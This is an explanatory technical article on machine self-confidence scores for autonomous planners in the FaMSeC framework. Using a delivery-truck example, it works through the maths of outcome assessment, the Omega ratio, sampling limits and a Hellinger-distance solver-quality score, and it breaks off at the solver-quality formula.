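# Choosing self-confidence metrics for autonomous systems that reflect real reliability

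## What a self-confidence score is and where it comes from

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal someone has set. Delivery robots, survey drones and planetary rovers are examples. The people who deploy these systems usually cannot inspect the software that makes the choices, yet they must judge beforehand whether the system can do a task. One proposal is to have the system compute and report a self-confidence score, which is a number that rates its own ability to do a given task to a given standard. Roboticists call this machine self-confidence.

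Such a score is useful only if it tracks the system's reliability, meaning how often the system meets the standard under the conditions in which people use it. Whether it does depends on how the score is produced. A planning system can base a score on several sources, including its model of the world, the algorithm that searches for a plan, the outcomes it simulates and its record of earlier tasks. The most developed scheme for turning these into scores is the Factorized Machine Self-Confidence framework (FaMSeC), which began at the University of Colorado Boulder in 2016. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) gives the fullest account of it.

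### The delivery truck

Israelsen and colleagues explain their scores with a deliberately simple problem. An autonomous truck carries doughnuts through a road network to a destination. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Ground sensors give some indication of where the gang is. A human dispatcher, who doesn't know the truck's software in detail, decides before each run whether to let it go ahead.

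To plan, the software needs the problem in mathematical form, and the usual form is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- The states are the situations that can arise. In the truck problem a state is a pair of positions, one for the truck and one for the gang.
- The actions are the truck's options at each time step: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay in place.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, for every state and action. In some of the group's experiments the truck reaches the intersection it was heading for with probability 0.7, and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one.
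- The rewards are numbers that encode what the user wants. The truck loses 100 points for every time step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching the destination uncaught.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Using an MDP also means assuming that the software always has the gang's current location. If sensor coverage has gaps, the planner has to work with probabilities over the gang's position, and the problem becomes a partially observable MDP. Israelsen and colleagues use the simpler MDP.

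They chose the reward values arbitrarily and used others in their experiments, but the choice still matters. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) subtracts only 1 point per time step in an earlier version of the problem, where an unmanned vehicle escorts a VIP past a pursuer. Ten steps cancel the reward for a successful delivery when each step subtracts 100 points, but it takes a thousand steps when each subtracts 1, so a planner then has much more reason to take longer to evade the pursuer.

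A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It differs from a route, because the right turn at an intersection may depend on where the gang has got to. The usual measure of a policy is its value, the average total reward it earns from a given state onwards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, E is the average over all the ways the run could go, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 1,000 five steps ahead counts for about 774. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

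An example with invented figures shows the trade-off. At a fork, the truck can take a short road, which takes two time steps and has a 30% chance of capture by the gang, or a long road, which takes five steps and has a 5% chance. The example assumes that every capture comes after one step on the road, and it ignores the discount. On the short road, a safe run earns 1,000 − 200 = 800 points and a capture loses 1,100, so the average is 0.7 × 800 − 0.3 × 1,100 = 230. On the long road, a safe run earns 500 points and the average is 0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 1,100 = 420, so the optimal policy is to take the long road.

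A solver is the algorithm that turns an MDP into a policy. Value iteration, the classic exact solver, repeatedly goes through every state and action, revising its estimate of each state's value until the estimates settle. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the problem. The two road networks in the group's main experiments have 13 and 45 intersections, which give 169 and 2,025 pairs of positions. Adding a second gang to the larger network would give 91,125 combinations of positions. Robots with limited time and hardware therefore tend to use approximate solvers.

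Monte Carlo tree search, the approximate solver in the truck experiments, plans by sampling possible futures. Starting from the present state, it picks an action, draws the next state at random according to the transition probabilities, and repeats this until it reaches a fixed depth. It then uses the rewards from this simulated run to update its estimates for the actions along the way, and starts again from the present state. The rule for picking actions favours those that have done well so far, but reserves some trials for those with few samples. After the last run, the truck takes the action with the best estimate. The designer sets the number of runs, the depth, and a constant that controls how much the search explores. With suitable settings and enough time, the result comes arbitrarily close to the optimal policy, but poor settings can lead to very bad choices. At the fork, for example,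 a search deep enough to reach the end of the short road but not the long one finds only penalties on the long road. It will choose the short road unless it has some other estimate of what lies beyond its depth.

### Competence, confidence, reliability and trust

In FaMSeC, whether the truck is good at its job depends on the competency standard an evaluator sets, which is the minimum acceptable level of result or behaviour. Israelsen and colleagues give examples such as a delivery time, a rate of successful deliveries, an acceptable fraction of damaged doughnuts, or the number of police tickets and complaints. A dispatcher, the bakery's owner and a city official could each set a different standard for the same truck.

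At the fork, the choice of standard determines which road is more likely to succeed. If the standard is a total reward of at least zero, the long road meets it 95 per cent of the time and the short road 70 per cent. If the standard is 600 points, the long road never meets it, since its best result is 500, while the short road still does 70 per cent of the time. Changing only the standard therefore makes the policy with the best average reward useless to this evaluator.

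Competence is the degree to which a system can achieve what the standard demands in a particular context. The context includes the road network, the weather and the computing hardware, and a planner that copes well with one town may be incompetent in a larger one. Reliability is the success rate an observer would measure over many runs in that context. Confidence is a figure the system itself computes. Israelsen and colleagues defined it in 2018 as an agent's "perceived ability to achieve assigned goals", after allowing for uncertainty about the world, about the agent's own state, and about its reasoning and execution. In practice, "perceived" means that the system derives the figure from information it already holds.

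As Israelsen and colleagues use the term, confidence depends on both how likely a plan is to succeed and by what margin. Engineers who work with safety margins would hesitate over a plan that is very likely to succeed but only just, and they want the score to reflect that hesitation. This is reasonable, but it makes the score harder to check. Anyone can check a stated probability of 0.9 by counting how often success follows, but a score that mixes likelihood with margin doesn't correspond directly to a success rate.

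Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, define a user's trust as a psychological state in which the person willingly depends on something, having considered its characteristics. Among the components of trust, they single out the user's beliefs about the system's competence, its predictability and the normality of the situation as targets for a system's reports. They also distinguish trust from the behaviour that follows from it, such as dispatching the truck, cancelling the run or taking over the controls. Users can rely on a system too much (misuse), use it too little (disuse) or deploy it in the wrong setting (abuse). They cite 2003 work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's stated trust without a matching change in what they did. A display could also raise trust in a truck that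 the gang catches three times in ten, so users' trust in a system is poor evidence that its score is accurate.

### The five factors

A planner can fail because the task is hard, because the search was too shallow, or because the model of the roads is wrong, and a single number would not show which of these was the cause. FaMSeC therefore scores five parts of the decision process separately. The last column of the table shows how Israelsen and colleagues want each score to behave, which they worked out from hypothetical variations on the truck problem.

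| Factor | Question for the evaluator | Desired behaviour in the truck problem |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment (I_O) | Do the predicted results of this task meet the standard? | Falls when the dispatcher adds a stop far from the destination or shortens the time allowed |
| Solver quality (I_S) | Are the solver's approximations good enough for this task and model? | Rises with the number of futures the tree search samples |
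| Model validity (I_M) | Is the planner's model a good enough stand-in for the real world? | Rises when the model represents time and space more finely |
| Intent alignment (I_A) | Does the formal task match what the user wanted? | Falls when it is unclear which rewards express the dispatcher's wishes |
| Past performance (I_H) | What do earlier attempts at this or similar tasks suggest? | Low on a first run, and low after failures on the same roads |

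The names have changed over the years. For instance, *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) lists intent alignment as "command interpretation". The authors do not consider the five exhaustive.

Only outcome assessment and solver quality have worked formulas in the framework's 2025 statement. Outcome assessment weighs the simulated results above the standard against those below it, and solver quality compares the policy's simulated results with those of a slower or better-resourced reference solver. For the other three factors, Israelsen and colleagues discuss candidate measures and open problems but give no worked calculation on the truck. This is partly because those factors have to assess the MDP itself, which largely reflects the designer's judgement and the user's wishes, and there is no obvious quantity to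 compare it with. The two finished factors take the MDP as given and examine how well the software solves it and what results follow. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) acknowledge in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that work on these two assumed the other factors were ideal, as if the system had understood the user perfectly and its model described the task exactly, which is a large assumption for a truck that has to cope with a real gang.

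### From expert judgement to computed scores

The term "machine self-confidence" goes back to Hutchins and colleagues (2015). In their approach, experts who knew a system's design judged where its perception and decision-making were likely to break down, and coded the scores by hand for a display that alerted supervisors. Experts can account for things missing from the system's own model, but they have to assign a value in advance for every scenario the system might meet. For the truck, that would mean every combination of road network, starting positions, destination and time limit.

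Others were already looking for ways to automate the job. Papers at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) symposium *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* covered topics ranging from robots that pick parts out of bins to adaptive flight control. In their 2015 symposium paper, Kuter and Miller proposed searching for contingencies that would make a plan fail, then testing whether the planner could repair the plan to work around them. The more of these contingencies a plan survives, the higher the confidence in it. Israelsen and colleagues object that the method relies on a fixed store of knowledge about the task and so suits only well-understood settings.

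Two steps in 2016 led to the present framework. Sweet and colleagues combined the probability of success with the sensitivity of that probability to uncertain data, so that confidence in a forecast would be lower when its data were less certain. Aitken's master's thesis at Boulder made outcome assessment the first factor that could be calculated, and Aitken and colleagues set out the five-factor scheme in a workshop paper that year. The 2018 paper added a method for solver quality. More recently, *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* applied the framework to aircraft, with a more general form of outcome assessment. In all of this work, the planner calculates the scores from quantities it already generates while setting up and solving the task, so no expert has to rate each scenario.

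The case for leaving this to the planner rests partly on an analogy with the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating, say, an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Along with each estimate, the filter computes how large its error is likely to be. Israelsen and Ahmed point out that engineers rely on this error figure, and they hope for planners that earn the same trust. The analogy is fair, but as they also note, engineers trust the figure only after comparing it with simulations where the true position is known and with real sensor data.

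### When the system computes a score, and from what

An evaluator can ask for an assessment before, during or after a task. Before a run, the dispatcher wants to know whether to send the truck. During the run, a closed road may call for a new assessment. Afterwards, an assessment might help decide whether the software or hardware needs an upgrade. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the calculations are similar at all three stages, but the data differ. Assessments during and after a task can use what the truck has actually done, whereas an assessment beforehand relies on simulated runs. The earliest assessment is therefore the least grounded in real road conditions, but it is the only one that can prevent a bad run from starting. The worked formulas for outcome assessment and solver quality are calculated before a run, as was the score that operators received in the navigation experiment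 of *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022).

The evaluator supplies the standard, so the system cannot change it. The central difficulty is that the results the system measures against that standard mostly come from what Israelsen and colleagues call "the agent's own rendition of the task". No designer can put everything into that rendition. The truck's model may include the gang's usual habits but leave out how bad weather affects the sensors or how heat affects the onboard processor. One factor can give reason to doubt another, which offers some protection, but only if one of the factors can detect the fault in the model.

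In the fork example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to stop chasing the truck and wait in ambush on the long road, where it now catches the truck three times in ten. The truck's model still has the old figure of one in twenty. The software simulates its runs, finds that 95 per cent of them meet a standard of zero points, predicts an average of 420, and takes the long road. The true success rate is 70 per cent and the true average is 20 points, well below the 230 available on the short road. Checking solver quality would not reveal the error, because the policy is the best one for the model. Running ten thousand simulations instead of a thousand would not help either, because it would only make the estimate of 95 per cent more precise. To discover the ambush, the system needs evidence from outside its model, such as the outcomes of its own real deliveries or reports from other trucks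 on the same road.

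## Outcome assessment: scoring the predicted margin of success

Outcome assessment (I_O) summarizes the results of many simulated runs as a number between −1 and 1. A positive score means results above the evaluator's standard outweigh those below it, and a negative score means the reverse.

### Why expected reward is a poor report

The planner already has one measure of its likely performance, the expected reward, which it maximised when it chose the policy. But expected reward is an average, so it leaves out most of what a dispatcher would want to know. At the fork described earlier, the long road has an expected reward of 420 points, but nineteen runs in twenty earn 500 and the other loses 1,100. A road that earned exactly 420 every time would have the same expected reward and no risk of capture.

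The scale of the figure is arbitrary too. If a designer doubles every reward and penalty, the truck drives exactly as before and its expected reward rises to 840. Israelsen and colleagues describe rewards as "algorithmic tuning knobs" that designers adjust until the system behaves acceptably, so the numbers need not mean anything to the system's users. An evaluator could set a minimum expected reward for every state and check the policy against each one, but that would take 2,025 minimums for the group's larger road network, many for situations the truck would rarely encounter.

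Their remedy is a second utility function, which they call a meta-utility. The planner uses the built-in utility to find a policy, so that utility needs a form that a computer can optimise. Once the policy exists, the meta-utility rates the gap between the results the policy produces and the results the evaluator wants. The evaluator can give it almost any shape because no planner has to optimise it. FaMSeC uses it only for reporting, and the system does not change its behaviour in response. Israelsen and colleagues want a meta-utility to give higher ratings to policies with higher expected rewards, and its ratings to be close to the way people judge uncertain results.

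### From simulated runs to a score

The calculation needs a result, z, that the system can read off from each run. In the truck problem, z is the total reward without the discount. The software plays out the task many times in its model, following its policy and drawing each next state at random, and records z each time. The evaluator supplies a minimum acceptable result, z*. Two averages then summarise the runs:

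UPM = average of (z − z*), counting runs below z* as zero

LPM = average of (z* − z), counting runs above z* as zero

The names stand for upper and lower partial moment. Both averages cover all the runs, so each reflects how often the result lands on that side of z* as well as how far from it. The ratio UPM/LPM is 1 when the two sides balance, but it has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to read. A last step squeezes it into a fixed range:

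I_O = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

A ratio of 1 gives a score of 0, a ratio of 3 gives 0.5 and a ratio of 19 gives 0.9. The general formula raises both averages to a power k, which sets how steeply the score changes near zero. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate it with k = 1. Partial moments come from finance, where analysts use them to compare investments, and Aitken's 2016 thesis introduced them to this work. McGinley and Ahmed call the ratio a measure of the "expected margin of success".

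With z* at zero, the long road at the fork has a UPM of 0.95 × 500 = 475 and an LPM of 0.05 × 1,100 = 55. Its score is 420/530, or 0.79. The short road has a UPM of 560 and an LPM of 330, which gives a score of 0.26.

The 420 in the first of those fractions is the average result minus z*, which always equals UPM minus LPM. UPM plus LPM equals the average distance of a run from z* in either direction, so the score is the average margin divided by the average distance. The arbitrary scale of the rewards doesn't affect the score, because doubling every reward and z* doubles both parts of the fraction. The score only partly solves the problem with averaging. Its sign depends only on whether the expected result exceeds z*, so a dispatcher who looks only at the sign learns no more about risk than they would from the expected reward.

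A system can also score 1 by succeeding narrowly. LPM is zero whenever every run clears the minimum, so a truck that always beats z* by a single point scores 1. Israelsen and colleagues describe that score as certainty that the system will "vastly overperform", although their own synthetic examples show the same effect. Giving narrow success the top score is hard to reconcile with their wish for a score that falls when a plan is likely to succeed but only just.

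### The truck in easy and hard road networks

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on trucks whose policies came from value iteration. These policies were optimal for the model, so a low score had to reflect the difficulty of the task. The researchers set z* at zero, a standard that the truck meets if it arrives uncaught within ten steps.

In a typical problem, 10,000 simulated runs fell into two clusters, one for deliveries and one for captures. Captures were slightly more common, and the score was negative. A further comparison used three road networks, with 1,000 runs in each. In the hardest network, the truck could not reach its destination without being captured. No run ended above zero, so UPM was zero and the formula gave −1. The second network had few paths to the destination, and the truck got through only if the gang moved the right way. The score was higher but still showed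 a marked lack of confidence. The third network had several escape routes and several ways to the destination, and its score was much higher.

The scores rank the networks correctly, but the networks differ so plainly that this is an easy test. The ranking also depends on a sound policy. When the solver had not finished computing the policy, the score in the third network fell to −1.

Total reward is a narrow measure of how well the truck copes. A truck that dodges the gang for fifteen steps and then delivers every doughnut ends on about −500, which counts as a shortfall. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for time on the road pushes the optimal policy towards riskier driving, and that the score then measures only the ability to arrive quickly. Removing the penalty would change what the total measures, so they would need a new z*.

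### Where the score departs from the chance of success

A score of zero means that expected gains and losses balance, which happens at a different success rate on each of the two roads out of the junction. On the short road, a delivery earns 800 points and a capture loses 1,100, so they balance when the truck gets through 58 per cent of the time. On the long road, where a delivery earns only 500, they balance at 69 per cent. A dispatcher who took zero to mean an even chance of delivery would therefore underestimate the truck's chances on both roads.

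The gap can be far wider, so that a system that usually fails scores higher than one that usually succeeds. Suppose z* is zero and a task has a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −9. UPM and LPM are both 0.9, so the score is 0, which is neutral. Another task has a 10% chance of +90 and a 90% chance of −1. Its UPM is 9 and its LPM is 0.9, so it gets a high score of 0.82.

Both numbers are calculated correctly. The second task earns 8.1 points on average, so it is a good choice for the owner of a large fleet who can absorb many small losses, but not for a dispatcher who needs this morning's doughnuts to arrive. The score measures whether the task pays off on average, but because it is called "confidence", people may read it as the chance that a particular delivery will succeed.

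Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that counts only probabilities. It belongs to a family of ratios in which each margin is raised to a power α before averaging. The standard score uses α = 1. With α = 0 every margin counts as 1, so UPM becomes the probability p of meeting the standard, LPM becomes 1 − p, and the score becomes

I_O = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The two tasks above now score 0.8 and −0.8, in line with their success rates. But this version does not account for how bad a failure is. If the loss in the first task were 9,000 points instead of 9, the score would still be 0.8, whereas the margin version would drop almost to −1. Israelsen and colleagues regard the probability-only version as coarse for most purposes and recommend it mainly for tasks that can only succeed or fail. One of their synthetic cases has equal chances of +25 and −5, which scores 0.67 on margins and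 0 on probabilities alone.

The probability-only version is better for a reader who wants to know about reliability, because anyone can convert it back into a success rate and compare that with what happens. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) uses forecasts of this kind. Its system learns a model of the world from recorded behaviour, simulates whole runs under the agent's policy, and sorts them by outcome using criteria the user picks. A display could also show the success rate and the LPM side by side, so the dispatcher could see the chance of failure and its severity separately.

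The probability-only version has a misleading name. Israelsen and colleagues call it the Omega ratio, a term from finance. But Keating and Shadwick (2002), in *A Universal Performance Measure*, introduced Omega as a comparison of gains and losses by size as well as likelihood. For a threshold r, they define it as

Ω(r) = ∫ᵣᵇ [1 − F(x)] dx / ∫ₐʳ F(x) dx

Here F(x) is the probability of a return no higher than x, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns. The upper integral equals the average excess above r, because a return 200 points above r adds its probability to 1 − F(x) across those 200 points and so contributes 200 times its probability. The lower integral likewise equals the average shortfall below r, so Ω is UPM/LPM with α = 1.

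Keating and Shadwick's companion note, *An Introduction to Omega* (2002), applies the name "Omega ratio" to this quantity and treats the plain ratio of the likelihood of gain to the likelihood of loss as a separate, simpler comparison. The *Omega ratio* entry in the glossary of the trade publication Risk.net and a blog post from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, also describe the probability-weighted version. The Omega ratio used in finance is therefore FaMSeC's standard score before it is compressed into its final range. An engineer who wants the probability-only version but uses an "Omega ratio" function from a finance library will probably get the probability-weighted one.

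### Whether a better policy scores higher

Israelsen and colleagues' first requirement is that a meta-utility should rise and fall with expected reward. The margin score fails this test in simple cases. With z* at zero, a policy with even odds of +20 and −10 has an average reward of 5 and a score of 0.33, but a policy with even odds of +8 and −2 has an average reward of 3 and a score of 0.60. The first policy is optimal, yet a system that switched to the second would report more confidence despite a lower expected reward.

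They state as an ideal that a higher expected reward should always bring a higher score, and that equal expected rewards should bring equal scores. This should not be a strict requirement, because the score would then rank policies exactly as expected reward does, whatever the spread of results. It could not account for risk, which is the purpose of a meta-utility. A weaker property does hold, which is that a policy never gets a lower score than another if it is at least as likely to reach every possible level of result.

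In the two examples the score at least errs towards caution, since it favours the policy with smaller losses, but it does not always do so. The table gives the scores for both roads at the fork as the evaluator raises the minimum.

| Minimum result z* | Long road, margin score | Long road, probability-only | Short road, margin score | Short road, probability-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
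| 300 | 0.46 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.40 |
| 480 | −0.61 | 0.90 | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| 600 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.57 | 0.40 |

When the minimum standard, z*, is 480 points, the long road has the higher average and meets the standard 95 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the short road. Yet its margin score is negative and lower than the short road's. Safe runs on the long road exceed the standard by only 20 points, while captures miss it by 1,580, so the average result falls below it. The score is the average margin relative to z* divided by the average distance from z*. When the average is below the standard, a wider spread of results, as on the short road, therefore raises the score towards zero, whereas it lowers the score when the average is above the standard.

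Keating and Shadwick regard such reversals as a merit. They compare two investments that both return 2 on average, one with twice the standard deviation of the other. An investor who counts anything under 3 as a loss should prefer the more volatile one, which beats 3 about 43 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for the other. If the threshold is 1, the steadier investment is the better choice. This reasoning is sound for someone who needs a high return and has no other way to get it. But in the truck example the gamble does not improve the odds of meeting the standard, so the argument does not justify giving the long road a lower score.

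### Who sets the minimum result

So much depends on z* that it matters who chooses it, and no calculation can supply the number. Keating and Shadwick make the same point about investors, whose threshold might be the rate of inflation for a fund that pays a pensioner's income, or a benchmark index for a growth fund. Israelsen and colleagues leave the choice to human evaluators, and concede that it could be "a major undertaking" to make sure they have the knowledge and objectivity to choose well.

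When the result is total reward, the evaluator also has to set the threshold in reward points, a unit the designer defined. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* objects that this requires familiarity with the reward function. A dispatcher can easily say that the doughnuts must arrive by eight o'clock, but would struggle to say whether that is worth 200 points or 480.

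The choice of z* is also open to abuse, because anyone who picks it after seeing the simulated results can produce almost any score. Keating and Shadwick show that Omega always falls as the threshold rises, so I_O falls from 1, when z* is at or below the worst possible result, to −1, when it is at or above the best. A truck manufacturer could set the minimum for the fork at −1,100 and truthfully report a perfect 1 for both roads. The obvious safeguard is for the evaluator to fix z* before the simulations run.

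Another option is to show the score for a range of minimums, which Israelsen and colleagues call a confidence profile. McGinley and Ahmed designed a prototype display along these lines for a lunar rover. It shows the distribution of predicted results, marks several possible minimums on it, and links points on the curve to routes on a map, so an operator can explore how the rover's confidence changes with the minimum.

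### How many runs are enough

A sample of simulated runs gives good estimates for common events but can miss the rare disasters that matter most. If the true success rate is 95 per cent, an estimate from 1,000 runs will usually be within about one and a half percentage points of it. But an event that happens once in 5,000 runs will be absent from a batch of 1,000 with probability (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 82 per cent. The chance of missing it is still 14 per cent with 10,000 runs, and it takes about 15,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

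This affects the margin score badly because one extreme result can dominate LPM. Suppose that one run in 5,000 ends in a serious crash that the evaluator values at −1,000,000 points, and every other run earns 500. With z* at zero, the true score is 0.43. A system that simulates 1,000 runs cannot produce a score close to this. It will report exactly 1 in 82 per cent of its assessments, −0.33 if one run crashes, and −0.60 if two do.

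*An Introduction to Omega* claims that Omega "is not plagued by sampling uncertainty", because it is calculated directly from the observed returns and requires no estimates. This is true only when Omega describes past data, and an autonomous system uses it to forecast.

A perfect score should therefore be reported with the number of runs used to calculate it. If none of 1,000 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. More runs narrow this range, but computing time grows in proportion to the number and length of the runs, which limits how many a truck can do when it has to plan on its own hardware.

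### Prospect theory and other weightings

The second thing Israelsen and colleagues want from a meta-utility is some agreement with human judgement. The obvious candidate is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people actually weigh uncertain prospects. It departs from ordinary expected utility in three ways. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, they give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and they overweight the probability of extreme results. As a meta-utility the theory takes this form:

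M = ∫₋∞ˡ v(z) d[w(F(z))] + ∫_g^∞ v(z) d[−w(1 − F(z))]

The function v turns each result into a felt gain or loss, and w distorts the cumulative probabilities F. Losses end at l and gains begin at g, and in the simplest case both equal z*.

The margin score keeps prospect theory's reference point but drops the other two features. It weighs losses and gains equally and uses probabilities undistorted. If losses counted double, the task with a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −9 would go from break-even to clearly bad, with a value of 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9. Israelsen and colleagues decided against prospect theory because v and w are hard to work out for an individual user. Another reason to hesitate is that the theory describes, among other things, how people misjudge probabilities. A report that built in the same distortion would reflect the system's reliability less accurately, even if users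 found it natural.

They suggest other variants to separate cases that the margin score treats alike. For example, even odds of +1 and −1 score zero, and so do even odds of +10 and −10. One variant raises α to 2, which squares the margins and so emphasises large ones. The task with a rare loss of 9 then falls from 0 to −0.8, which is a sensible warning, but the task that fails nine times in ten rises from 0.82 to almost 1, and the symmetrical pairs still score zero. The other variant distinguishes these pairs by setting separate thresholds for gains and losses. If gains start at zero and only results below −5 count as losses, the ±1 task scores 1 and the ±10 task scores 0.33. However, the evaluator then has to choose a second number.

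### Generalised outcome assessment

The more promising change is to stop measuring results in reward points. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the reward-based score beside an alternative that they consider more intuitive, generalised outcome assessment (GOA). The user picks a result that matters in its own right, such as the battery level at the end of a flight or the number of waypoints the aircraft reached. The system sorts the simulated runs into classes of that result, ranks the classes from worst to best as z = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and finds the share P(z) of runs in each. The user names the lowest acceptable class, z*. The two averages become sums:

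DUPM = sum of (z − z* + 1) × P(z) over classes at or above z*

DLPM = sum of (z* − z) × P(z) over classes below z*

The score is (DUPM − DLPM)/(DUPM + DLPM), as before. The first sum includes an extra 1 because a run in the lowest acceptable class is a success and would otherwise contribute nothing. With only two classes, failure and success, the formula reduces to 2p − 1, the probability-only version.

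With more classes, the score depends on how the user draws the boundaries. Suppose an aircraft should visit at least three of six targets, and half of its simulated flights visit two while the other half visit all six. If each count from zero to six is a separate class, DUPM is 0.5 × 4 = 2, DLPM is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the score is 0.6. If the only classes are "fewer than three" and "three or more", the score is 0, although the flights and their 50 per cent success rate are the same. The choice of classes is arbitrary, as the scale of the rewards was, but users can at least see the classes and argue about them.

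The 2022 paper tested a simulated aircraft on holding its altitude and keeping its sensors on a single target zone. Its 2025 successor, *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, sets a harder task. A fixed-wing drone with a 2.6-metre wingspan has 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it can, in calm air or in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The aircraft predicts its own motion with a neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights of random manoeuvres in a simulator. At every time step, the planner tries many sequences of control movements in this learned model, picks the one with the highest reward, and carries out only the first action in that sequence before planning again.

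The reward function in this study shows why a score in reward points can mislead. Each target earns 10 points, while contact with the ground subtracts 0.01 points per time step. The planner may fly well with these values, but a flight that reaches one target and then crashes earns far more than a safe flight that reaches none. The crash would hardly affect whether the total reward passes a threshold. With GOA, the operator can get separate scores for targets, battery and altitude.

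The study reports that GOA captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the results that mattered to the mission. This is useful evidence that the score responds to conditions as well as to the task. However, the wind was constant, and its velocity makes up three of the 18 quantities in the learned model's input state. The experiment therefore tested a difficulty that the model can represent, and it does not show how the score would behave in weather that the model has no variable for.

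## Solver quality: judging a plan when the best plan is unknown

A low outcome score may mean either that the task is too hard or that the planner stopped searching too soon. Solver quality (I_S) should distinguish these cases. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues compared it to an athlete's ability, which is separate from the state of the game. A strong player may be too far behind to win, and a weak one may misjudge the chances of winning.

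The natural measure of solver quality is how far the truck's policy falls short of the optimal one, but the truck can't calculate this because it doesn't have the optimal policy. Israelsen and colleagues also require the measure to work for different kinds of solvers, such as value iteration and tree search, and to extend to tasks the system hasn't encountered, since a delivery truck keeps getting new towns, starting points and destinations.

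### What to compare

One option is to compare the values that two solvers assign to each state. A state has only one optimal value, so a solver whose values differ from those of a good reference has made an error. But the two solvers may not value the same states. On the network with 45 intersections, value iteration produces a value for each of the 2,025 pairs of positions, while tree search estimates values only for those it reaches from the truck's current state.

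Coverage, the share of states and actions that a policy takes into account, is easier to compare but is a weak indicator of quality. Value iteration stopped after two sweeps produces a policy that covers every state but may still drive the truck into the gang. A well-tuned tree search can choose well while covering only a small fraction of the states.

FaMSeC instead compares the total rewards that each policy earns over many simulated runs. This works for policies from any solver, and outcome assessment already requires the runs of the truck's own policy. It also treats two policies as equal when they take different routes but get equally good results, which a comparison of their actions would not do.

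The main drawback is computing time, although Israelsen and colleagues expect simulating a policy to usually take less time than finding it. This is true of value iteration, which computes a policy once. But tree search plans again at every step, so simulating 1,000 ten-step deliveries takes 10,000 searches, while the real delivery takes ten.

### The trusted solver and the surrogate

FaMSeC uses the policy of a trusted solver in place of the optimal policy. The trusted solver is an algorithm with more time, memory or processing power than the truck has on the road. It could be value iteration, or the truck's own tree search run to a greater depth with more simulated futures. The solver the truck actually uses is called the candidate.

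The trusted solver used as a reference doesn't have to be optimal. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues allowed that it might be "abysmal", and expected any reference to do very poorly on some tasks. They now ask for one that is "sub-optimal but still fairly good". The choice matters a great deal, because a candidate solver that matches a poor reference gets the same score as one that matches a perfect reference.

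The truck can't run the trusted solver before each delivery; if it could, it wouldn't need the candidate. Instead, engineers work in advance on larger computers to train a surrogate, a model that predicts the rewards the trusted solver would earn on a new task. They run the trusted solver on a set of training tasks, simulate its policy many times on each, and record the rewards. They also describe each task by a few features, such as the number of intersections and the probability that the truck ends up where it was heading. The surrogate, a regression model such as a neural network, learns to predict the mean and spread of the rewards from these features. Before a delivery, the truck enters the new task's features into the surrogate, simulates its own policy, and compares the resulting rewards with the prediction.

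The idea comes from empirical hardness models, which Kevin Leyton-Brown and colleagues developed to predict how long an algorithm will take on a particular problem. They worked on NP-complete problems, a large family for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Theory gives the worst-case running time for problems of a given size, but two problems of the same size can take very different times in practice. An empirical hardness model learns from past runs which features of a problem go with long running times. FaMSeC uses the same method to predict rewards instead of time. Rewards are harder to predict because the truck's reward on a single run depends heavily on luck.

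### The formula and its misprints

To compare the two sets of rewards, Israelsen and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, H, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

H² = 1 − ∫ √(P(r)Q(r)) dr

P(r) and Q(r) are the probability densities of a total reward r under the two policies. If the distributions are identical, the integral is 1 and H is 0. If they have no rewards in common, the integral is 0 and H is 1. In practice the method summarises each distribution by its mean μ and standard deviation σ and treats it as a bell curve (a Gaussian), which gives

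H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)² / 4(σ_c² + σ_t²))

with c for the candidate and t for the trusted solver.

The distance has two shortcomings as a score. It is never negative, so it cannot show which solver is better, and it ignores the scale of the task. Suppose the two means are 1 and 2 and both policies give almost the same reward every time. The distributions don't overlap, so H is 1, although a difference of one point is trivial if rewards on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000. The formula therefore adds a sign and a scale factor:

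M = sign(μ_c − μ_t) × √(|μ_c − μ_t| / (r_H − r_L)) × H

I_S = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M))

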